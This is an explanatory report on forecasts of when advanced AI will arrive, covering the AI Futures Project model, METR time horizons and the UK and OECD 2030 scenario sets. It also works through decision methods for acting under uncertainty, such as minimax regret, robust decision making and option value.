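In 2020, the median forecast on Metaculus put general AI decades away. By July 2026, the median had moved to October 2032, and the median for an easier milestone, "weakly general AI", was August 2028. Forecasters who had already taken all the evidence into account would be about as likely to move a date later as earlier. A large move in one direction may therefore mean that Metaculus users were slow to absorb new evidence, although a few real surprises could have the same effect.

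Forecasters who expected fast progress have erred in both directions. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a US forecasting group, describes AI taking over AI research and becoming superhuman within about three years, faster than its authors' own median forecasts. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a discussion on the forum LessWrong, compared the scenario with results that August. The scenario's curve had the 80% time horizon reaching four hours by the end of 2025, but GPT-5 managed 25 minutes. On SWE-bench, a test of fixing real software faults, the best score was 75%, compared with 85% in the scenario. Mythos Preview reached only about three hours the following spring, so the scenario was at least four months early on time horizons.

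Forecasters then went from overestimating the pace of AI progress to underestimating it. According to Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, METR's findings at Anthropic imply that AI was speeding up AI progress by a factor of 1.7 in November 2026, five months earlier than in the scenario. Three months before, the forecasters' own model had given a speed-up of that size by November a probability of less than 4%, even with its most aggressive settings. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, according to Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (Wiblin, 2026), Rob Wiblin of the career-advice charity 80,000 Hours describes finishing a piece on why people were expecting AGI later just as the evidence began to favour an earlier date.

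### How the AI Futures model produces a date

The project's model forecasts several milestones, starting with the Automated Coder, the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. A later milestone, the Superhuman AI Researcher, applies roughly the same test to all the company's human researchers. The model first estimates how much effective compute (compute adjusted for better algorithms) an Automated Coder would need, then projects when a company will have it. In the model, effective compute grows faster as AI takes over more of the research, so the later milestones arrive sooner.

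Until the summer of 2026, the forecasters chose the time horizon they thought an Automated Coder would have and worked out how many doublings remained before AI reached it. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), Daniel Kokotajlo cut the required 80% horizon from three years of work to one because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. He also lowered his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to four. His median forecast for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028.

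A simplified calculation shows what each change does. It starts with Opus 4.6's 80% horizon of about 70 minutes in February 2026 and counts a working year as 2,000 hours. It leaves out any speed-up from AI doing research.

| Required 80% horizon | Doubling time | Automated Coder |
|---|---|---|
| Three years | 5.5 months | October 2031 |
| One year | 5.5 months | January 2031 |
| Three years | 4 months | March 2030 |
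| One year | 4 months | September 2029 |
| One year | 4 months, each doubling 10% shorter than the last | May 2028 |
| One year | 4 months, each doubling 20% shorter than the last | August 2027 |

Cutting the required horizon to a third brings the date forward by only six to nine months, so whether the right figure is one year or three matters less than it may seem. The last two rows assume superexponential growth, in which each doubling takes less time than the one before. Moving from no shortening to 20% per doubling brings the date forward by two years, and a few years of noisy measurements are not enough to determine which rate is right. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, say that disagreement over this assumption can lead to "vastly different predictions". They also doubt whether any finite time horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder.

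They therefore added two other ways to set the requirement. The one they prefer uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. An uplift of 1 means no speed-up, so they track the uplift minus 1 and estimate its doubling time *D*. If *U*₀ is the uplift now and *U*\* the uplift at the milestone, the wait is

*t* = *D* × log₂((*U*\* − 1)/(*U*₀ − 1)).

Going from an uplift of 1.5 to one of 5, for example, takes three doublings. In the full model, the doublings get faster as AI automates more coding tasks, but the AI Futures Project finds that growth stays close to exponential while the milestone is still far off. The other method uses revenue. In the discussion of the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, one suggested sign of an approaching Automated Coder is that AI coding products earn nearly as much as all software engineers combined. Revenue is easy to audit, but it also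 depends on prices and on how quickly customers adopt a product.

After METR's report on Anthropic, the forecasters tried several methods and published the results on 10 November 2026. Extending the recent rate of progress in a straight line gave a Superhuman AI Researcher by late 2027. Extending staff reports of how much AI speeds up their work gave mid-2028. The runs of the forecasters' full model that matched a 1.7-fold speed-up in November gave a median of February 2027. All the forecasters now think the milestone will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development by much. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028.

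The methods agree more closely than their evidence justifies. Most of them rely on the same developments at one company, as described in a heavily redacted report. The staff reports came from informal polls and interviews. Users of Anthropic's best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express, yet progress had only about doubled. The February date is also weak because it comes from the few runs that matched an outcome to which the forecasting model had given a very low probability. The forecasters could not establish why the model had been wrong, so its later predictions may be wrong too.

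### The case for slower progress

Naam bases his case on evidence that the length of tasks AI can complete is growing more slowly on companies' own tasks than on tests. He also estimates that the original *AI 2027* scenario's figure for real tasks is more than 100 times too high. If the slower growth continues through 2027, his case will be strong.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor separate progress in AI methods from the building of useful products and from their spread through the economy. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electric motors because owners had to redesign the buildings and the work. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread at a similar pace, especially where mistakes can injure people. They also think much knowledge comes only from trying things in the real world, which a more capable system cannot speed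 up very much. According to Newsroom America, Kapoor said he was not surprised that models did poorly at open-ended work in METR's November tests, and he welcomed the more creative tests.

Their argument is convincing for hospitals and courts but less so for AI companies, which can adopt their own models as soon as they finish training them. In October 2026, the median researcher at OpenAI used AI agents that would have cost $2,400 a day at list prices, 62% more than in September, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). A company could therefore automate much of its own research while most other workplaces changed little.

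Research itself may have bottlenecks. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models. If AI speeds up a fraction *f* of the work by a factor *s* and leaves the rest alone, the overall speed-up is

1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*).

Speeding up half of the work 12-fold makes the whole only 1.8 times as fast, and no speed-up of that half could more than double the pace of research. AI could speed research up further only by doing some of the other half. METR saw no evidence at Anthropic of significant bottlenecks that would prevent further progress, but part of its analysis of bottlenecks is redacted. This is perhaps the hardest part of the dispute to judge from the published evidence.

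The philosopher Toby Ord expects progress to slow appreciably from 2027 because developers are using up two sources of improvement. One is reinforcement learning, in which a model may work for hours and receive only a pass or a fail, so the developer learns less from each unit of compute as tasks get longer. The other is letting a model compute for longer before it answers, which the user must pay for with every answer. Wiblin disagrees on the second point because he thinks this extra computing has contributed less to recent gains than people believed.

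*METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about the January 2026 data, makes a related argument for expecting growth in time horizons to slow in 2026 or 2027. They were growing about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024. While reinforcement learning used a tiny share of a developer's compute, the developer could increase it much faster than the total budget. Going from 1% to 50% of the budget multiplies it by 50, but after that it can at most double unless the budget grows. The arithmetic is sound, but the data do not yet show a slowdown. The doubling time of 3.6 months reported in November 2026 still amounts to tenfold growth a year.

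LEAP's experts also expect slower progress. Murphy and colleagues found that the vast majority of the panel's forecasts fall far short of AI company leaders' warnings about imminent superintelligence. Some of the gap between 2027 and 2050 comes from different milestones, since a company could automate its own research well before AI outperformed professionals in every field at a reasonable price. But the forecasts still differ when the milestones are similar. The AI Futures forecasters give at least 35% to the automation of all white-collar work before 2028, while LEAP's answers imply only 20% for AGI by 2039. The panel answered before METR's report came out, and its record on short-range questions suggests that its dates are too late, but this does not justify adopting the earliest date forecast.

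### Using a spread of forecasts

A planner can turn the two views into one distribution by giving each a weight. Suppose the fast view puts the chance of full white-collar automation before 2028 at 50%. LEAP did not ask about that date, but 2% is a reasonable guess from its later ones. If the planner gives the fast view one chance in five of being right, the combined probability is

0.2 × 50% + 0.8 × 2% = 11.6%.

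This is well above the 5% threshold for a cheap precaution against a large loss, and far below the 50% threshold for equal losses. The cheap precaution would remain worthwhile until the weight fell to about 6%. The fast forecasts assume no substantial deliberate slowdown, so a planner who expects governments or companies to impose one should lower the 50% first.

The reasons behind a forecast are worth recording with the number, but summaries often leave them out. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, complained in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) that the Institute's blog post had made its forecasters sound "bullish" about AI beating them at forecasting, while the full report was more nuanced. Readers can also use the reasons to check whether forecasts rely on the same evidence. For example, five forecasts that all depend on METR's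 visit to Anthropic should not count as five separate confirmations.

Planners can watch for evidence that bears on each reason. If agents' success on OpenAI's longer research tasks grows as fast as METR's test horizons, Naam's case for a widening gap will fail. A doubling time that lengthens to six or seven months during 2027 would support Ord's argument. Uplift studies that time engineers with and without AI would be better evidence than polls of staff, and similar findings at a second company would make the acceleration at Anthropic look less like a special case. Before the results are known, a planner can write down which of them would change the decision, and by how much.

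Forecast dates will keep moving, since a small change in how fast progress accelerates can shift a milestone by years. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, but he would be surprised not to see something close to it by the end of 2028 if nobody slows development. He rejects plans that need more time than that, as well as plans that depend entirely on 2027 and have no fallback if it takes longer.

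## Building scenarios and testing plans against them

A stress test can show that a plan depends on one future, as when a staffing plan makes sense only if AI automates office work by 2028. Planners take several scenarios, ask how the plan would perform in each and change the parts that fail. Besides forecasting what AI systems can do, a scenario describes who controls them, how widely people use them and how governments react. Any of these other factors can make a plan fail even if its capability forecast is right.

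The UK's Government Office for Science has built two sets of AI scenarios for 2030 and published much of its working, so outsiders can follow the method and see where it relied on judgement.

### From 32 combinations to five scenarios

The Office drew up its first set in 2023 for the UK's AI Safety Summit that November. It consulted more than 70 experts and chose five "critical uncertainties", factors that matter a great deal to the future of AI and are hard to predict: capability, ownership and access, safety, use, and geopolitics. For each it defined two extreme but plausible outcomes for 2030, which gave 32 combinations.

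It then compared the outcomes in pairs and removed every combination containing an incompatible pair, a technique known as morphological analysis. Five uncertainties with two outcomes each give 40 pairs to compare and 32 possible combinations. Rejecting one pair removes eight combinations, so a few judgements about which outcomes can coexist determine much of the result. Thirteen combinations remained, and experts voted for the five they considered most diverse and informative, which were not necessarily the most likely.

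The Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024) describes five scenarios. In *AI Disappoints*, capability improves more slowly than many expected and investors look elsewhere. In *AI Disrupts the Workforce*, companies automate jobs with capable but narrow systems, and the public turns against them. In *AI 'Wild West'*, many different groups, including authoritarian states, have moderately capable systems. In *Unpredictable Advanced AI*, highly capable open source models cause harm through misuse and accidents. In *Advanced AI on a Knife Edge*, one system may have become too general for anyone to test in every use.

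The Office deliberately left out largely favourable futures. Most of its experts thought governments would have to act to bring one about, and the Office wanted scenarios in which the UK had not yet acted, so that a ministry could add its own policy and see what changed. The drawback of this "policy off" design is that every scenario assumes years of UK inaction, which the Office calls implausible.

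### The 2026 revision

The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (June 2026) keeps the basic method of the first set of scenarios. The Office separated AI's effect on jobs from the use of AI, bringing the number of uncertainties to six, and scored each from 1 to 5. These scores allow 15,625 combinations, but four of the five new scenarios closely resemble scenarios in the first set.

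| Scenario | Capability | Access | Security | Adoption | Job displacement | Global cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

The scenarios follow three capability trajectories. In Slow Burn and Open Frontier, progress slows and AI outperforms people at a minority of cognitive tasks. In Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy, progress continues until AI matches most people at most of these tasks. In Take-Off, AI outperforms experts at virtually all of them.

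Scenarios on the same trajectory can still turn out very differently, so a minister who knew exactly what AI could do in 2030 would not know which to expect. In Augmented Growth, legal limits and a shortage of compute keep people involved in most tasks, firms use AI mainly to produce more, and unemployment stays stable. In Transformation Economy, the models are equally capable, but two US companies supply most users, firms replace staff quickly, and only half of the people who lose their jobs find new ones.

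Annex C explains how the new scenarios differ from the old ones. The Office now thinks AI is unlikely to disappoint conclusively, because developers can find new uses for existing models, so *AI Disappoints* became Slow Burn. The annex lowers this scenario's adoption score from 2 to 1 and raises its access score from 1 to 2, although the scenario's own description gives access a 3. *AI 'Wild West'* became Open Frontier, and the Office cut its capability score from 3 to 1 so that it would represent a slowdown. *AI Disrupts the Workforce* became Transformation Economy, and its adoption score rose from 3 to 5 because AI cannot displace workers on a large scale unless many firms use it.

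The Office also merged *Unpredictable Advanced AI* into *Advanced AI on a Knife Edge* to make Take-Off, cutting the safety score from 4 to 1 and the cooperation score from 2 to 1. Augmented Growth is the only entirely new scenario, added to give a more balanced picture of risks and opportunities.

The scores are relative, so the slow scenarios are easy to misread. A capability score of 1 still means systems substantially more capable than those of 2026. In Slow Burn, progress slows only after 2028, and by 2030 AI writes nearly all code. A department that reads Slow Burn as "AI stays roughly as it is" will prepare for a future that is not among the UK scenarios.

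The set also has no scenario in which AI is very capable but few organisations use it. All three scenarios with a capability score of 3 or more score at least 4 on adoption. The Office acknowledges that law, culture or restricted access could keep adoption low. Narayanan and Kapoor expect something close to the missing scenario in fields where mistakes can injure people, so the omission is serious for a hospital or a court. Users can add the scenario by rerunning Augmented Growth with adoption set to 1 or 2.

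The middle trajectory may be less of a continuation than its name suggests. By 2030, its AI systems complete software tasks that could take an experienced person a month or longer, with few errors. Opus 4.6 had an 80% time horizon of about 70 minutes in February 2026. From there, AI would reach a working month in spring 2030 if the horizon doubled every seven months, or in mid-2028 if it doubled every four. The Office uses the seven-month rate in its evidence annex, but it also reports that the 50% horizon grew from about four minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026, which is a doubling roughly every three months. It warns that its scenarios do not simply extend this trend. If the recent rate does last, though, the middle trajectory would represent a mild slowdown, at least for software.

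### Three ways to use the scenarios

The Office recommends three exercises. The first, backcasting, starts from a future that the government wants and works back to the present. Suppose the government wants the shared safety standards of Augmented Growth by 2030. Allies might have to agree on them by 2029, laboratories able to check compliance would have to exist before then, and the next budget would have to fund those laboratories. The Office asks users to separate the steps the UK controls from those it can only influence. In this example, the UK can fund the laboratories itself but cannot make other countries agree to the standards.

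Stress testing starts instead from a policy, such as a hypothetical scheme, paid for out of income tax, that retrains people for new office jobs after AI has replaced them. In Slow Burn, few people need it because AI displaces mainly junior staff in a few sectors. In Open Frontier, more people apply, but most find work anyway, often at much lower pay. The scheme is poorly targeted in Augmented Growth, where most people keep their jobs and need to learn to direct teams of AI agents while still employed.

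The retraining scheme does worst in Transformation Economy. Unemployment rises to recession levels, so applications soar, while income tax receipts fall and welfare spending rises. In Take-Off, the economy grows quickly, but the new jobs are mostly physical or face-to-face, so retraining for office work doesn't help people find work. The test suggests three changes: funding the scheme from a broader tax base, opening it to people in work, and offering courses in trades and care. The first two would help in several scenarios, so the ministry could make them now. It could also design the courses now but wait to fund most of the places until displacement begins to rise.

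In the third exercise, planners introduce a shock, such as a policy that fails, a trend that stops or an unexpected event. In the Office's example of a failed policy, safety checks agreed with leading developers turn out not to work because nobody can test a general system in every application. Shocks can reveal weaknesses in a plan that the original scenario does not. The retraining scheme, for example, may survive Augmented Growth as written but fail if the US suddenly restricts access to the AI tools the scheme teaches.

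The Office also asks planners what they would measure to know which future was approaching. One possible measure is the gap between open-weight models, which anyone can download, and the best closed models. The gap was about three months when the Office wrote. It narrows in the Open Frontier scenario but reaches about 18 months in Transformation Economy. If it grew to a year, planners would have reason to revisit any plan that relied on cheap open models.

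### How the health department used them

The Department of Health and Social Care adapted the scenarios to its own field, and the Government Office for Science presents the result as a case study. The department treated high AI capability as given and saw the strategic question as how the UK would deploy, govern and benefit from advanced AI. It reinterpreted four of the other uncertainties for health and care. Access, for example, came to mean the ability to run AI at scale and the resulting dependence on suppliers, and global cooperation came to include whether the UK builds or buys its AI.

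The department chose three scenarios (Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off) and extended each further into the future. It examined the same subjects in all three, including patient experience, the workforce and equity, so that it could compare the results. It then interviewed clinicians, regulators, academics and others, analysed the transcripts by theme and used them to refine the scenarios.

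If officials treat AI capability as given and leave out a scenario, they also leave out the other events in it. In Slow Burn, the AI market falls in 2028, many start-ups collapse and public opposition deters some uses in healthcare. In Open Frontier, hostile groups frequently disrupt critical infrastructure with AI-enabled cyberattacks. A hospital could lose a software supplier or suffer an attack however capable the best model is. Treating capability as given still has some merit, because officials have limited time for workshops and, even in Slow Burn, AI outperforms experts in fields where a computer can check the answers.

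The choice also affects adoption, which the department still regarded as uncertain. Its three scenarios score 4, 5 and 4 for adoption. Unless the department changed those scores when it rewrote the scenarios, it tested its strategy only against futures where organisations adopt AI quickly. That assumption fits healthcare poorly, because approval, integration and training take years.

Planners who don't test a plan against slow AI progress can miss a large potential loss. Suppose a health service will need 1,000 more radiologists by 2035 but trains only 400 because it expects AI to do the work of the other 600. In the fast scenarios, the plan works and saves money. If AI reaches hospitals late, the service is short of 600 doctors who take many years to train. In the threshold formula *p* > *C*/(*C* + *L*), this shortage is part of *C*, the cost of preparing for a capability that does not arrive.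 Without a slow scenario, *C* may look close to zero, and almost any preparation for advanced AI will seem worthwhile. Adding Slow Burn to the exercise would have taken perhaps one more round of workshops.

### The OECD's four rates of progress

In February 2026, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) published a set of scenarios that does include a plateau. In *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026) consider it plausible that progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. Their scenarios vary AI capability and mostly leave out jobs and politics. They describe each future using nine indicators, such as language, creativity and physical manipulation, each rated on a scale where 5 means human level. The best systems of late 2024 scored 2 or 3 on all nine.

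Hobbs and colleagues drew most of their scenarios' content from literature and expert interviews, and extrapolated trends to make them concrete. The table applies their assumptions to GPT-5's 80% time horizon, which was 26 minutes in August 2025, with the first doubling taking seven months.

| OECD scenario | Assumption | 80% horizon in mid-2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Stalls | Growth stops at twice the observed horizon | 52 minutes |
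| Slows | Each doubling takes 30% longer than the last | About 12 hours |
| Continues | Every doubling takes seven months | About 135 hours |
| Accelerates | Each doubling takes 10% less time than the last | More than a month |

In the last scenario the wait for several doublings is the sum of a shrinking series. If the first doubling takes *D*₀ and each later one is shorter by a fraction *r*, they take *D*₀, *D*₀(1 − *r*), *D*₀(1 − *r*)² and so on. The time to *n* doublings is

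*T* = *D*₀ × (1 − (1 − *r*)^*n*) / *r*,

or simply *n* × *D*₀ if *r* is zero. Hobbs and colleagues call their 10% figure "relatively arbitrary" and report how the date would move with other values. At 30%, AI as capable as in their fastest scenario would arrive in 2027, at 3% in 2034 and with no acceleration in 2037. About 20 doublings from August 2025 reproduce these dates. The last column shows what happens if the first doubling takes four months instead.

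| Shortening per doubling | 20 doublings, *D*₀ = 7 months | 20 doublings, *D*₀ = 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | July 2027 | September 2026 |
| 10% | September 2030 | July 2028 |
| 3% | June 2034 | September 2030 |
| None | April 2037 | April 2032 |

Changing *r* from 3% to 10% moves the date by almost four years when *D*₀ is seven months. Events have already ruled out the combination in the top right corner. The formula also cannot hold for long, because *T* approaches *D*₀/*r* as *n* grows. If *D*₀ is seven months and *r* is 10%, AI would pass every finite horizon by June 2031.

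Twenty doublings also mean little as a task length, since they would take GPT-5 from 26 minutes to about 227 years of human work. Hobbs and colleagues stop extending the curve at one month because they think the measure breaks down beyond that. The dates are most useful for seeing how much depends on *r*, and a planner should not put any of them in a schedule.

### Checking the plateau

"Stalls" is the easiest of the four to check because it sets a ceiling. Hobbs and colleagues give GPT-5's 50% horizon as 217 minutes in their text but 137 in their table. The larger figure looks like a unit conversion error, since 137 minutes is two hours and 17 minutes. Twice 137 minutes is about four and a half hours. METR measured 12 hours for Opus 4.6, which was released in the same month as the paper.

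The comparison is not quite fair, because METR had changed its test suite in January and GPT-5's estimate had risen by 55% on the new tasks. On the new scale, the ceiling is about seven hours. Opus 4.6 is still above it, but its confidence interval starts at 5.3 hours, so this result alone does not establish that the ceiling was exceeded. Claude Mythos Preview is much stronger evidence, because its 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes is more than three times the 52-minute ceiling, and a change of tasks is unlikely to explain such a large difference.

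Mythos Preview was also ahead of the OECD's other three scenarios. They all start from a doubling time of about seven months, so by the spring of 2026 they had barely diverged, and each implied an 80% horizon of roughly an hour. Because the four scenarios cover a very wide range for 2030 but a narrow one for the first year, planners who use them for near-term decisions should vary the initial doubling time as well as the acceleration.

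All this tests only one measure, the length of software tasks in METR's suite. Hobbs and colleagues looked at seven kinds of task and found a doubling time of 20 months in autonomous driving. Naam's estimates of the 80% horizon on real research tasks inside AI companies are still well below 52 minutes. Progress could also stall later, at a higher level. The scenario remains useful if planners move the ceiling to twice the horizon they observe when they start.

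### Comparing different sets

The OECD and UK scenario sets agree on the main possibilities, but this is weak confirmation because they share people and text. The Government Office for Science cites the OECD paper and thanks its lead author, Hamish Hobbs, among its external experts. Both documents use the same words to describe the robots in their fastest scenarios.

The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, divided the possibilities differently in *Advanced AI: Possible Futures* (2025). Two of its five scenarios, a plateau and a take-off, differ mainly in how far the technology advances. The other three differ more in who holds power: states in an arms race, states that reach a diplomatic settlement, or a few very large companies. A foreign ministry may find this division more useful than the OECD's. However, a diplomatic settlement is itself a policy, so a ministry testing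 a treaty proposal would do better to start from a future without a settlement, as in the UK's "policy off" design.

### Whether scenarios need probabilities

Neither the UK nor the OECD set gives probabilities, and critics can fairly object that a planner then cannot rank the options unless one does better in every scenario. Usually each plan does better in some scenarios and worse in others. For example, a programme might lose £100 million if AI progress slows and gain £50 million if it continues or takes off. By the threshold formula, the programme is worthwhile on average only if the probability of a slowdown is below one third. A planner can use the scenarios to estimate the gains and losses, but not to tell whether the probability is below one third.

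Planners who avoid estimating how likely a slowdown is tend to assume a probability by accident. A planner who weights the five UK scenarios equally gives a slowdown a probability of 40%, because two of the five are slow, and rejects the programme. Using only the health department's three scenarios implies a probability of zero, and the planner approves it. The experts who voted in 2023 wanted a diverse set, so the number of scenarios on each trajectory doesn't indicate how likely that trajectory is.

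There are reasons why both sets of scenarios leave out probabilities. The Government Office for Science treats them as outside its scope and points out that the real future will mix elements of several scenarios or move from one to another. The five scenarios are therefore not mutually exclusive, and their probabilities would not need to add up to 100%. A detailed scenario is also very unlikely to come true exactly as written. If it had six independent features, each with a 50% chance, all six would occur together only one time in 64, so a percentage attached to Transformation Economy would mean little.

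This argument is weaker for the three capability trajectories, which come much closer to covering all the possibilities without overlap. Experts can forecast such outcomes, and the LEAP panel tried to do so for slow, moderate and rapid progress, although the wording of the question spoiled the answers. Hobbs and colleagues argue instead that the evidence is too weak to discount any of their four scenarios, and that the experts they consulted had little confidence in their own predictions. This justifies not publishing precise probabilities, but it does not show that the four scenarios are equally likely. A planner who cannot rule out a stall may still have grounds for thinking it less probable than continued growth.

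A ministry can leave probabilities out of the scenarios and add its own range when it has a decision to make. If its advisers put the chance of a slowdown between 10% and 30%, the programme passes because the whole range is below the one-third threshold. If they put it between 20% and 50%, the range includes the threshold, and the ministry cannot decide from the scenarios alone. It could then redesign the programme to lose less in a slowdown, or use methods that compare options without probabilities, such as minimax regret and robust decision making.

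## Choosing whether to act now or wait

A ministry that has estimated what each option would cost in each scenario can compare the options with or without assigning probabilities to the scenarios. Suppose it is considering three options for frontier models: pass no rule, impose strict limits at once, or pass "prepared powers", a law that lets a regulator restrict models but takes effect only when tests find a dangerous capability. The costs in this table are invented and are in billions of pounds. Each is the harm from AI plus the burden of the rule, minus any benefit the rule brings.

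| Option | Slow progress | Continued progress | Accelerated progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 0 | 20 | 100 |
| Prepared powers | 3 | 8 | 30 |
| Strict rule now | 20 | 12 | 15 |

### Expected cost and regret

The expected cost of an option is its cost in each future multiplied by the probability of that future, added up. If the ministry gives slow and continued progress a probability of 40% each and accelerated progress 20%, having no rule costs

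0.4 × 0 + 0.4 × 20 + 0.2 × 100 = 28.

Prepared powers cost 10.4 on the same basis and the strict rule 15.8, so prepared powers are the best choice.

Minimax regret needs no probabilities. The regret of an option in a given future is its cost minus the cost of the best option for that future. The ministry finds the largest regret for each option and chooses the option whose largest regret is smallest.

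| Option | Slow | Continued | Accelerated | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 0 | 12 | 85 | 85 |
| Prepared powers | 3 | 0 | 15 | 15 |
| Strict rule now | 20 | 4 | 0 | 20 |

Prepared powers are again the best option, but a ministry that cared only about the worst possible cost would choose the strict rule, which never costs more than 20.

A drawback of minimax regret is that adding an option nobody would choose can change the result. Suppose an adviser adds a total ban on new models, costing 60, 40 and 5 in the three futures. The ban's largest regret is 60, so the ministry rejects it. But the ban reduces the lowest cost under accelerated progress from 15 to 5, which raises the largest regret of prepared powers to 25 and leaves the strict rule's at 20. The ministry would now choose the strict rule, although the costs of both options are unchanged. The method also gives an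 unlikely future as much weight as a likely one. It is most useful for checking whether a choice depends on disputed probabilities, and less reliable as the only basis for a decision.

### Where a forecast would change the choice

If *q* is the probability of accelerated progress and the other two futures are equally likely, prepared powers cost 5.5 + 24.5*q* and the strict rule costs 16 − *q*. The two costs are equal when *q* is about 41%, so prepared powers cost less at estimates of both 10% and 30%. Having no rule costs least only if slow progress is more than 80% likely.

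The table also shows the most that a better forecast could be worth. With a perfect forecast, the ministry could always pick the best option for the future that was coming. This would save about 2.2 on average if the chance of acceleration is 5%, 4.2 if it is 20% and 7.1 at the switching point of 41%. Forecasting research is therefore worth most to a ministry near a switching point.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) similarly advises governments to use forecasts to structure scenarios and warns against optimising a plan around one date.

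### Robust decision making

A table with three columns leaves out most of what could go wrong. Robust decision making is a form of stress testing on a much larger scale, in which analysts run a plan through thousands of simulated futures, varying everything they are unsure about. They record where the plan misses its goals, look for conditions that the failures have in common, change the plan and run it again. *Robust Decision Making (RDM)* (Lempert, 2019) describes the aim as making better decisions without better predictions. The research organisation RAND uses the method for water, energy and coastal planning, according to its *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration* (2025).

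Suppose, for example, that prepared powers cost 30 under accelerated progress only if the regulator uses them within six months of a warning, and that each further month of delay adds 5. In the simulations, this plan would fail mainly where progress accelerated and the regulator was slow. With a seven-month delay, its largest regret equals the strict rule's. With a delay of just over 11 months, it also loses its advantage in expected cost. The ministry could limit the delay by hiring staff and setting up test laboratories in advance. If this adds 1 to the cost in every future and keeps the delay to six months, the plan's expected cost is 11.4 and its largest regret is 16, both still lower than the strict rule's.

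The regulator also needs a warning sign that comes early enough. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* suggests, as one sign, an AI system that can complete multiweek software projects on its own. GPT-6 Astra's reported horizon is one working week, and at the latest reported doubling rate, AI systems would reach two weeks in about four months. A regulator that waited for this sign before it began hiring could easily be too late.

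*The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026) argues that planners who predict first and act afterwards either cannot agree on a forecast or trust it too much. Robust decision making avoids some of these problems, but its results still depend on which futures the analysts simulate. A plan that succeeds in 90% of the runs does not necessarily have a 90% chance of success, just as two slow scenarios out of five do not make a slowdown 40% likely. No plan works in every imaginable future. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) suggests prioritizing measures that help in many futures and cheap protection against the most severe ones.

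### The value of waiting

Some decisions can wait until more is known. Suppose a company can spend 100 on a project that returns either 180 or 60 a year later, with equal odds, and that it discounts money by 10% a year. The average return is 120, so the value of acting now is

−100 + 120/1.1 = 9.1.

The company could instead wait a year, learn which return to expect and go ahead only if it is the good one. Half the time it would then spend 100 to receive 180 a year after that. In today's money, waiting is worth

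0.5 × (−100 + 180/1.1)/1.1 = 28.9.

Waiting is worth three times as much as acting now, even though the project looks profitable today. The gain comes entirely from learning, because if the company waited a year, learned nothing and went ahead anyway, the project would be worth only 8.3. The difference between 28.9 and 8.3 is the value of being able to avoid the bad project.

The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher described this benefit in 1974. *Metis AI* (2026), a paper on tasks that resist automation, explains their finding that when a decision is irreversible and its results are uncertain, remaining able to act differently later has a positive "quasi-option value". The economist Claude Henry independently showed in the same year that planners who replace uncertain results with their averages choose the irreversible option too often. The company would make this mistake if it looked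 only at the average return of 120.

Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck generalised the argument in 1994 by comparing an investment to a financial option, which gives its owner the right to buy something later at a fixed price. A company that invests gives up the option to wait, and should count the value of that option as a cost. In the example, a company that had to invest now or never should accept any price up to 109. If it can wait, it should invest now only at a price below about 64. At a price of 100, it should do so only if the chance of the good return is above 89%.

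Greater uncertainty makes waiting more valuable. If the possible returns were 200 and 40, the average would still be 120 and acting now would still be worth 9.1, but waiting would be worth 37.2, because the company would gain from the higher return and could avoid the lower one. In *Pilot Early, Commit Late*, Tewari (2026) proves a general version of this result for companies adopting AI and finds that uncertainty also raises the value of a small trial. Tewari is a venture capital investor. His model leaves out competition, which is often the main reason for a company to hurry.

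Competition and other drawbacks of waiting can reverse the result. If waiting cuts the good return from 180 to below 132, the company should act now. The same reasoning applies to a regulator, for whom the return is the harm that a rule prevents. With these numbers, the regulator should act now if delaying the rule by a year would make it prevent over 27% less harm in the bad case for society.

### Irreversible on both sides

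People sometimes use option value to argue for caution about AI and sometimes to argue against regulating it. Both arguments can be right, because AI development and regulation can each be hard to undo. Nobody can recall published model weights or reverse every harm that a model has caused. The owner of an unwanted data centre cannot recover most of what it cost. Rules also tend to last, since officials and companies organise their work around them, and firms that a rule protects from competitors will lobby to keep it.

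The same problem arises in climate policy, where cutting emissions too early wastes money and cutting too late may do permanent damage. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) includes an exercise in which a planner either acts now or waits for a better estimate of how strongly the climate responds to emissions. Waiting can be best if the planner learns quickly and the climate changes slowly, but early action is better if learning is slow and a dangerous tipping point could arrive soon.

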